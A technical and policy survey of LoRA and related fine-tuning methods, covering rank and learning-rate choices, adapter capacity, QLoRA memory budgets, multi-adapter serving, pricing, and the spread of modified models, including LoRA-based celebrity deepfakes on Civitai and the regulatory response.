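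The factor of 10 is an observation with no theory behind it. The obvious derivation predicts a factor equal to the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and the α of 32 that Thinking Machines used. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reports that the best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning are the same in one common setup, and that the best rate generally shifts with rank. Ten times the full fine-tuning rate is a sensible place to start a search if α and the starting values are similar to those Thinking Machines used.

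In some experiments, LoRA's loss also rose more than that of full fine-tuning once batches exceeded a certain size, and a higher rank did not help. Thinking Machines attributes this to training a product of two matrices, which behaves differently from training W directly. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing these results recommends batches of fewer than 32 examples, rank 256 for supervised training and ranks 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning. These are rules of thumb, since the Thinking Machines study gives no such cutoffs.

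### Does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

Thinking Machines found that, with these settings, LoRA learned as much per example as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and reached the same final loss. When a dataset was too large for the adapter, LoRA's loss kept falling, but more slowly.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues had reached a less favorable result in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama 2 models on code and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompts with answers or about 20 billion tokens of plain text. At the usual low ranks, LoRA did substantially worse than full fine-tuning. The gap was widest for models trained on plain text, and raising the rank to 256 largely closed it for those trained on prompts and answers.

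The two studies' results mostly agree once we account for the size of the data. A rank-256 adapter on all matrices of Llama 2 7B has about 640 million parameters and can store about 1.3 billion bits, using the common estimate of 2 bits per parameter. Text typically carries about 1 bit per token that the model cannot predict, so 20 billion tokens contain up to 20 billion bits. Much of that is detail the model doesn't need to memorize, but the gap is large enough that the adapter's capacity is likely to limit learning. Few companies fine-tune on that much text, but full fine-tuning is the safer choice for those that do.

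Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can still differ when they reach equal loss on the new task. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA preserved more of the base model's ability outside the training domain, and that the weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the trained matrices by their singular vectors, which are a matrix's component directions, ranked by strength. They found that LoRA added strong new directions unlike any of the base model's, which they call intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning did not.

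These intruder dimensions caused much of the forgetting that LoRA did produce. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training, the model regained some of its ability to predict ordinary text and lost little on the new task. When they trained one model on several tasks in a row, the intruder dimensions accumulated and LoRA did worse. LoRA may therefore lose its advantage in retaining earlier abilities if a developer keeps updating the same model.

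*Look Within or Beyond* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared PEFT with full fine-tuning on 20 datasets and 11 adversarial test sets. PEFT did well on standard tasks and worse on complex or adversarial ones. The paper also proves that PEFT can reach only some of the solutions that full fine-tuning can, but this is nearly true by definition and doesn't show how often the missing solutions matter.

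### Choosing a rank by counting bits

The rank has to be high enough for the adapter to store what the model learns from the data. One way to estimate the rank needed is to compare the adapter's capacity with the amount to be learned, both in bits. A model that assigns a text x the probability p(x) can encode it in −log₂ p(x) bits. Training lowers this number, and the reduction measures how much the model has learned about the text.

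Ordinary text is awkward for measuring capacity because a model can compress it either by memorizing it or by getting better at the language. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize*, avoided this problem by training adapters on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and a model could compress it only by memorizing it. They increased the number of sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped rising.

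On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. The amount depended on which matrices were adapted. Among three adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one on the feed-forward matrices stored 3.06 bits per parameter, the one on all matrices 2.99 and the one on attention 2.03. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the feed-forward adapter stored more than four times as much as the attention adapter, though the attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate. Prompt tuning with a similar number of parameters stored only 0.19 bits per parameter.

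Pretraining the base model did not increase how much the adapter could store. With one extra trained number to scale the model's output, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on a randomly initialized network and 2.96 on the pretrained one. Pretraining probably helps by making real data more predictable, which leaves less for the adapter to store.

These figures allow a rough check of whether an adapter is large enough. The user runs the dataset through the base model, adds up −log₂ p for all the tokens the model will be trained on, and compares the total with the adapter's capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, with 42 million parameters, can hold about 84 million bits, enough for about 84 million tokens at 1 bit per token. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that the adapter must memorize the dataset word for word. Thinking Machines considers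 it an open question how much capacity a model needs to learn only what carries over to new data.

In November 2026 Engram, a company that trains models for individual users, published a more exact version in *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset*. Engram derived a formula for the number of bits an adapter can learn at each rank, then calibrated the method on full transformers, using synthetic datasets with a known number of bits under the base model. In one example, a rank-6 LoRA stored 6.67 KB of a 6.75 KB dataset. Engram reports that its predictions of the necessary rank also held for real datasets.

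Engram finds that LoRA learns less per parameter as the rank rises, but Tan and colleagues measured 2.39 bits per parameter at rank 1 and 3.40 at rank 16. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) is closer to Engram, reporting that higher ranks stored more in total but could waste parameters. Part of the difference may be due to training time. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the rank-1 adapter stored 58 percent as many bits per parameter as the rank-16 adapter after 16,000 steps and 70 percent as many after 256,000, and it was still catching up when training stopped. Their model was also tiny, and they tested no rank above 16. For now, 2 bits per parameter is a reasonable planning figure for moderate ranks but may be too optimistic for very high ones.

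### Why reinforcement learning needs so little

In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. The company had expected this because policy-gradient methods give the model little information to learn from each answer. The gradient of an answer's log-probability comes from the model itself and contains no information about which answers are right. That information comes only from the reward, which provides about one bit per answer if an answer can only be right or wrong.

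Training on about 10,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 answers to each, provides at most one bit per answer, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter on all matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has 2.6 million parameters, which is far more than enough to store that information.

Tan and colleagues tested the argument by hiding random codes in the training data of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which the model could know only by memorizing them. Supervised training stored 92 percent of the bits of two-digit codes, while GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, stored none. One code appeared so often that the model attempted it 1,536 times, but the model got no such code right more than 10 times, so there was almost nothing to reward.

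A model can still memorize answers it already tends to give, despite the one-bit limit, because rewarding such an answer reinforces all of it. On three-digit addition, which the base model mostly got right, GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, while supervised training stored about 193 at similar accuracy.

The 13-parameter result of Morris and colleagues takes this to an extreme. Ordinary LoRA cannot go that low, since even at rank 1 each matrix needs d + k parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses

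W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the top singular directions of W, usually the top two. The P matrices are small, random and frozen. Only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ are trained, and all the weight matrices in the model can share them. Thirteen of these numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Three passes over GSM8K's 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem, produce 90,000 rewards, so training evidently required only a tiny part of the information those rewards could have carried.

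How much Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained on GSM8K is unclear. Morris and colleagues write that it rose from 76 percent to 91 percent after training 13 parameters, but their results table lists 88.2 percent for the untrained model and 76.0 percent for the smaller 3-billion-parameter version. With the higher baseline, the gain shrinks from 15 points to about 3, and the 83 percent they report for supervised training with 13 parameters is below the untrained model's score. The 88.2 percent figure comes from another group's experiments, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap.

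The harder benchmarks are better evidence. Training 13 parameters raised Qwen's accuracy from 64.6 to 74.6 percent on MATH500 and from 30.0 to 54.5 percent on AMC23, two sets of competition problems. Full fine-tuning reached 78.2 and 62.5 percent. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, though. Llama reached 85 percent on GSM8K with about 500 parameters but barely improved with fewer than five. *Bits That Count* reports a similar pattern outside this method: a few bits can be enough to reach much of a model's best performance if training elicits a skill that the model already has. A low rank is therefore a good default for reinforcement learning on tasks that the base model sometimes solves. These results are weak evidence about tasks that it never solves, since those produce no reward to learn from.

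### DoRA, PiSSA, LoRA+ and VeRA

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LoRA. DoRA splits each weight matrix into column lengths and column directions, trains the lengths and applies LoRA to the directions. PiSSA initializes A and B from the r strongest singular directions of W and freezes the rest of W. VeRA freezes random versions of A and B, shares them across layers and trains only two scaling vectors per matrix, which reduces the number of trained parameters per matrix from r(d + k) to d + r.

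LoRA+ gives B a higher learning rate than A. Thinking Machines points out that LoRA's settings partly duplicate one another. Adam's step size does not depend on the scale of the gradient, so multiplying B's learning rate by some factor scales B by the same factor. Multiplying α by that factor instead has the same effect on the product (α/r)BA. Without weight decay, LoRA+ is therefore equivalent to ordinary LoRA with a larger α.

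Many papers introducing LoRA variants reported better scores than LoRA, often without tuning LoRA's learning rate as thoroughly as the variant's. Two studies from 2026 repeated such comparisons and searched over learning rates for every method. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) covers ten LoRA methods. Some variants were slightly better in particular situations, but ordinary LoRA often matched or beat them, and the methods needed different learning rates.

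*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows that comparing methods at a single learning rate can be misleading. At a learning rate of one millionth, LoRA-GA, a variant that chooses its starting values from the gradient of full fine-tuning, scored 64.1 on GSM8K, while ordinary LoRA scored 52.8. LoRA-GA's first gradients were about 100 times larger, so it could learn at a rate far too low for LoRA. When each method used its best rate, LoRA scored higher than most of the variants on GSM8K and on a programming test. Most users will probably gain more from tuning the learning rate than from switching to a variant. VeRA and TinyLoRA are still useful when a smaller adapter file matters more than a small loss of accuracy.

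## Storing, serving and sharing the result

The usual tool for making and loading adapter files is PEFT, an open-source library that Mangrulkar and colleagues at Hugging Face released in 2022.

### The PEFT library

Hugging Face's *Quicktour* demonstrates the PEFT library on Llama 3.2 1B. The user loads the base model, writes a configuration that names the method and the matrices to adapt, and passes both to a function that wraps the chosen layers. The example applies rank-8 LoRA to the query matrices alone, which gives 524,288 trainable parameters, or 0.04 percent of the model. Ordinary training code then runs on the wrapped model.

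The PEFT library saves only the trained weights and the configuration. For OPT-350M, an older language model, the adapter weights take up 6.3 MB and the full model about 700 MB. To use the adapter, the user loads the same base model and attaches the adapter to it. The user can also merge the two and save a full-size model, which runs without the PEFT library but takes up as much disk space as a fully fine-tuned one. Unmerged adapters can share one copy of the base model, and the user switches between them by name.

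Besides LoRA, its variants and the older methods, the library supports methods that train only the layer normalization or the embeddings of chosen tokens, and orthogonal methods, which in effect rotate the weight matrices. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* warns that some methods do not work with quantized base models, with merging or with several adapters at once. In version 0.18, only LoRA and the newer RoAd could process a batch in which each text uses a different adapter, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. LoRA's broader software support is a practical reason to choose it even where another method scores slightly higher.

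### Mismatched base models and prompts

A LoRA update is a correction to one particular set of weights. If the base model has matrices of a different shape, loading fails with an error. The forum post *Size mismatch error in PEFT fine tuned model* describes a typical case in which a user had added special tokens to a Mistral model before training. The saved output layer had 32,002 entries, while a fresh copy of the base model had 32,000. Enlarging the base model's vocabulary before attaching the adapter fixes the error.

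A base model with the right shapes but different weights causes more trouble, because the adapter loads normally but the model performs worse. This can happen when a developer updates a model under the same name. The instructions for *BTL 3*, a coding adapter for Qwen3.6-27B, therefore specify the base model's revision by its 40-character code.

The prompt format also has to match the one used in training. Chat models expect special markers around each message, and an adapter may do badly with a different format, again without raising an error. Agents depend on the format even more, because they work through a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) reports that the effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the reasoning format and the harness's interface, although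 its results come from single runs.

A software update can affect how well saved soft prompts work. When the handling of attention masks changed in 2025, Hugging Face advised users to check that old soft prompts still performed as expected and, if they didn't, to retrain them or keep using the earlier software.

### QLoRA and the 4-bit base model

LoRA needs 16.7 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 16 GB of that holds the frozen weights. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) reduced this amount in *QLoRA* by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits. These weights can tolerate coarser rounding than trained ones because they receive no updates.

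QLoRA stores each weight in four bits, which can represent 16 values. It splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights, divides each block by its largest absolute value, and rounds each scaled weight to the nearest of 16 fixed levels. The levels are closer together near zero because trained weights roughly follow a normal distribution, so most are small. Each block's scaling factor must also be stored, which at 32 bits would add half a bit per weight. QLoRA quantizes these factors too, reducing the addition to 0.127 bits per weight.

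The GPU converts each matrix back to 16 bits when it needs it and then discards the copy. If Ŵ is the rounded matrix, the layer computes

Ŵx + (α/r)BAx

LoRA's matrices A and B stay in higher precision. Because they train with the rounded weights in place, they can correct some of the rounding error. Converting the rounded weights back to higher precision for each computation takes time, so QLoRA saves memory but not compute.

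The budget below is for Llama 3.1 8B with a rank-16 adapter on all the layer matrices. It assumes that the input embeddings and output layer, together about a billion parameters, stay in 16 bits, as they do in common software.

| Held in GPU memory | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | none | 16 GB | 5.7 GB |
| Trained weights, gradients and optimizer values | 128 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
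| Total before activations | 128 GB | 16.7 GB | 6.4 GB |

LoRA needs about an eighth of the memory of full fine-tuning. QLoRA needs about a twentieth, which can fit on a gaming GPU. Hugging Face recommends a tutorial that fine-tunes Llama 2 7B with QLoRA on a 16 GB card.

In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB GPU. Full fine-tuning would have needed more than 780 GB of memory. After 24 hours of training, the model reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score on a small set of prompts, but GPT-4 scored the answers, so this was weak evidence of equal quality.

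Qwen3.8-27B takes up 56 GB in 16 bits and 16 to 19 GB in 4 bits, according to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*. An adapter for it, *Qwen3.8 27B Lora 20260826*, has rank 64 and takes up 934 MB, or about 467 million parameters at 16 bits each. Training the adapter would take about 7.5 GB on top of the frozen weights, so QLoRA would need around 25 GB before activations, compared with more than 430 GB for full fine-tuning.

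Merging is less exact with QLoRA. The adapter was trained with the quantized weights Ŵ, so adding it to the original W gives a slightly different model from the one that was trained, and rounding the merged weights back to 4 bits introduces new errors. Keeping the adapter separate from the 4-bit base avoids both problems.

### Many adapters on one base model

Hu and colleagues illustrated the storage saving with GPT-3, which takes up 350 GB in 16 bits. One hundred fully fine-tuned versions would need 35 TB, while one base model and 100 adapters of 35 MB each would need about 354 GB. Those adapters had a rank of only 4. With the 934 MB adapter for Qwen3.8-27B, 100 versions would take up about 150 GB instead of 5.6 TB, still a 37-fold saving.

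The same sharing is possible in GPU memory. If a company merges every adapter, it needs a full copy of the model for each customer, and most copies sit idle much of the time. If it leaves the adapters unmerged, requests from many customers can go through the base model together. For request i, which uses adapter a(i), the layer computes

Wxᵢ + (α/r)Bₐ₍ᵢ₎Aₐ₍ᵢ₎xᵢ

The first term is the same operation for every request, so the GPU computes it for the whole batch at once. Only the second term, which is much smaller, differs from request to request.

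*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) is a serving system built on this idea. It keeps all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies to the GPU only those needed for current requests. Adapters share GPU memory with the stored keys and values of texts in progress, and both vary in size, so S-LoRA keeps them in a common pool of small, equal-sized pages to prevent unusable gaps. Its GPU programs handle adapters of different ranks in one batch without padding them all to the highest rank. In the paper's tests, a single GPU served up to 2,000 adapters, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program that then had only basic LoRA support.

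vLLM can now load LoRA adapters directly, and the instructions for BTL 3 use it this way. Unmerged adapters add some work to every request, so a company with one heavily used adapter does better to merge it. Sharing is worthwhile when no single adapter has enough traffic to keep a GPU busy.

### Current prices

Training runs can share hardware too. Thinking Machines sells LoRA fine-tuning through Tinker, a service where users write the training procedure and the company runs it on its GPUs. eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* explains that LoRA keeps costs down because the company can use one pool of compute for several customers' runs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025.

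Huynh (2026) reports in *Tinker Model Pricing* that training Qwen3-8B on Tinker costs $0.44 per million tokens from July 17, 2026, up from $0.40. At that price, three passes over 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $13. Reinforcement learning costs more per example because Tinker also charges for the answers the model writes. Huynh estimates that small models cost two to four times as much on Tinker as on rented GPUs, though the estimate appears on the blog of a company that sells GPU computing.

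These low prices come mostly from needing fewer GPUs and keeping them busy, and only a little from LoRA's modest saving in compute. Collecting good examples and testing the result can easily cost more than $13, and LoRA does not reduce that cost.

In November 2026, Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026) presented LoRA adapters for Qwen3.8-27B, one for each of three agent harnesses, trained by reinforcement learning inside the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, the model scored 39 percent in the pi harness without the adapter and 55 percent with it. Average use fell from 2,900 to 1,500 tokens per task, according to passages quoted in らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), a Japanese news report. An adapter like this can therefore lower the cost of running a model and raise its score, though the gain may not carry over to other harnesses.

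### The spread of modified models

The Hugging Face Hub is the largest public collection of models. It had just over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg analyzed 1.86 million in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They reconstructed the models' family trees from labels in which uploaders name the model they started from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants across five generations. Some lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

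These numbers overstate how many people teach models something new. Of Granite's 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned. Laufer and colleagues give no separate total for adapters, and such a total would miss merged LoRA models, which look like any other fine-tuned model. Many uploaders also leave out the name of the base model.

Modified models often lose the terms and documentation of the originals. In a set of some 320,000 pairs of original and modified models, the license differed in 15 percent, and the modified model's license was usually less restrictive. Google's Gemma license, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include its terms, yet it was most often replaced by the Apache 2.0 or MIT license, which have no such restrictions. The modified models' descriptions were about half as long as those of the originals, and about 30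 percent contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Much of the sharing of image-generation models took place on the site Civitai. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models there tagged "Celebrity", nearly all made to produce realistic images of a particular person. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Of about 2,000 such models the researchers examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 percent depicted women, and none came with any sign of consent. Some of the people depicted were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

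### PEFT's share of the responsibility

Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise of these models mainly to efficient fine-tuning. Eighty percent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged as LoRA. Guides on Civitai recommended 20 to 30 images of a person, and the maker of one video tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The popular image model Flux has 12 billion parameters, so full fine-tuning would take about 192 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. LoRA therefore made this kind of training possible on home computers, and its small files made thousands of variants cheap to host and easy to copy.

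The number of new deepfake models jumped in August 2024, when Flux was released and LoRA was already common. Hawkins and colleagues credit Flux's better images and its transformer design, which they say made LoRA more efficient to use. The second explanation is less convincing, because LoRA also works on older designs, and their sample contained more than 7,000 LoRA files for Stable Diffusion, an earlier family of models. Better image quality probably accounts for more of the jump.

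The share of model variants depicting real people also differed between hosting sites. Among the Flux variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, it was 35 percent on Civitai and 14.5 percent on Hugging Face. Among Stable Diffusion variants, it was 11 percent and 0.3 percent. Users of both sites had access to the same base models and training methods, so the gap probably reflects the sites' rules and communities. The comparison is rough because the Civitai sample contained only LoRA files and the researchers used a different download threshold for each site.

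None of this could have happened on the same scale without open-weight models. A company that offers fine-tuning only on its own servers can filter the outputs and close a customer's account. People who can download the weights can train and run a modified model without the developer's knowledge.

The same freedom helps researchers and small companies. Researchers at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the nonprofit Redwood Research were among Tinker's first users, running experiments in mathematics, chemistry and reinforcement learning, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Unveils ‘Tinker’ to Cut AI Training Costs*. A small company can adapt an open-weight model to its own documents and run it without sending those documents to anyone else.

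Speakers of languages that large developers neglect could benefit too, since an adapter for one language takes little compute to train and little space to store. The Hub's records show little sign of a broad shift toward these languages so far. More than 75 percent of the models with a language label were labeled as English, Chinese came second with 4.4 percent, and derived models tended to drop other languages in favor of English. This is partly because an adapter for one task often needs only one language. Reducing the compute needed for training also doesn't make up for a lack of text to train on.

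The low cost of fine-tuning helps people with harmful aims too. Many of the deepfake models were apparently intended for making sexual images of people who had not consented. Fine-tuning can also weaken a released model's safety training.

### What developers, hosting sites and regulators can do

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, because deleting the original download page does not remove the copies on other people's computers. If the developer releases a safer version, users can keep the old one and the adapters made for it. License terms are a weak safeguard because so many people publish modified models without them. Before release, a developer therefore has to judge what others could do with the model after fine-tuning, as well as how it behaves as released.

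Hosting sites have more control, since most users find modified models through them. Uploads are also concentrated enough that banning a few accounts could remove many files. One Civitai user had posted 975 of the "Celebrity" models. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models meant to produce realistic images of minors. Its rules on depicting adults were looser. They prohibited sexual images of real people on the site but did not clearly prohibit models that could produce them.

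Civitai changed this policy only under outside pressure. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site lost its credit card processor in May 2025. Civitai then banned models designed to depict real people, citing payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users had already copied many of the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an archive of Civitai pages that linked to copies on Hugging Face, whose rules ban sexual content made without consent.

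Legislators have concentrated on the images. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain's Online Safety Act also prohibits sharing such images. These rules let victims have pictures taken down, but they do little to stop someone from using an adapter file to produce new ones on a private computer.

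The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, but its rules for model providers mostly don't cover small modifications. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a LoRA user would have to process more than 7 trillion to reach that threshold.
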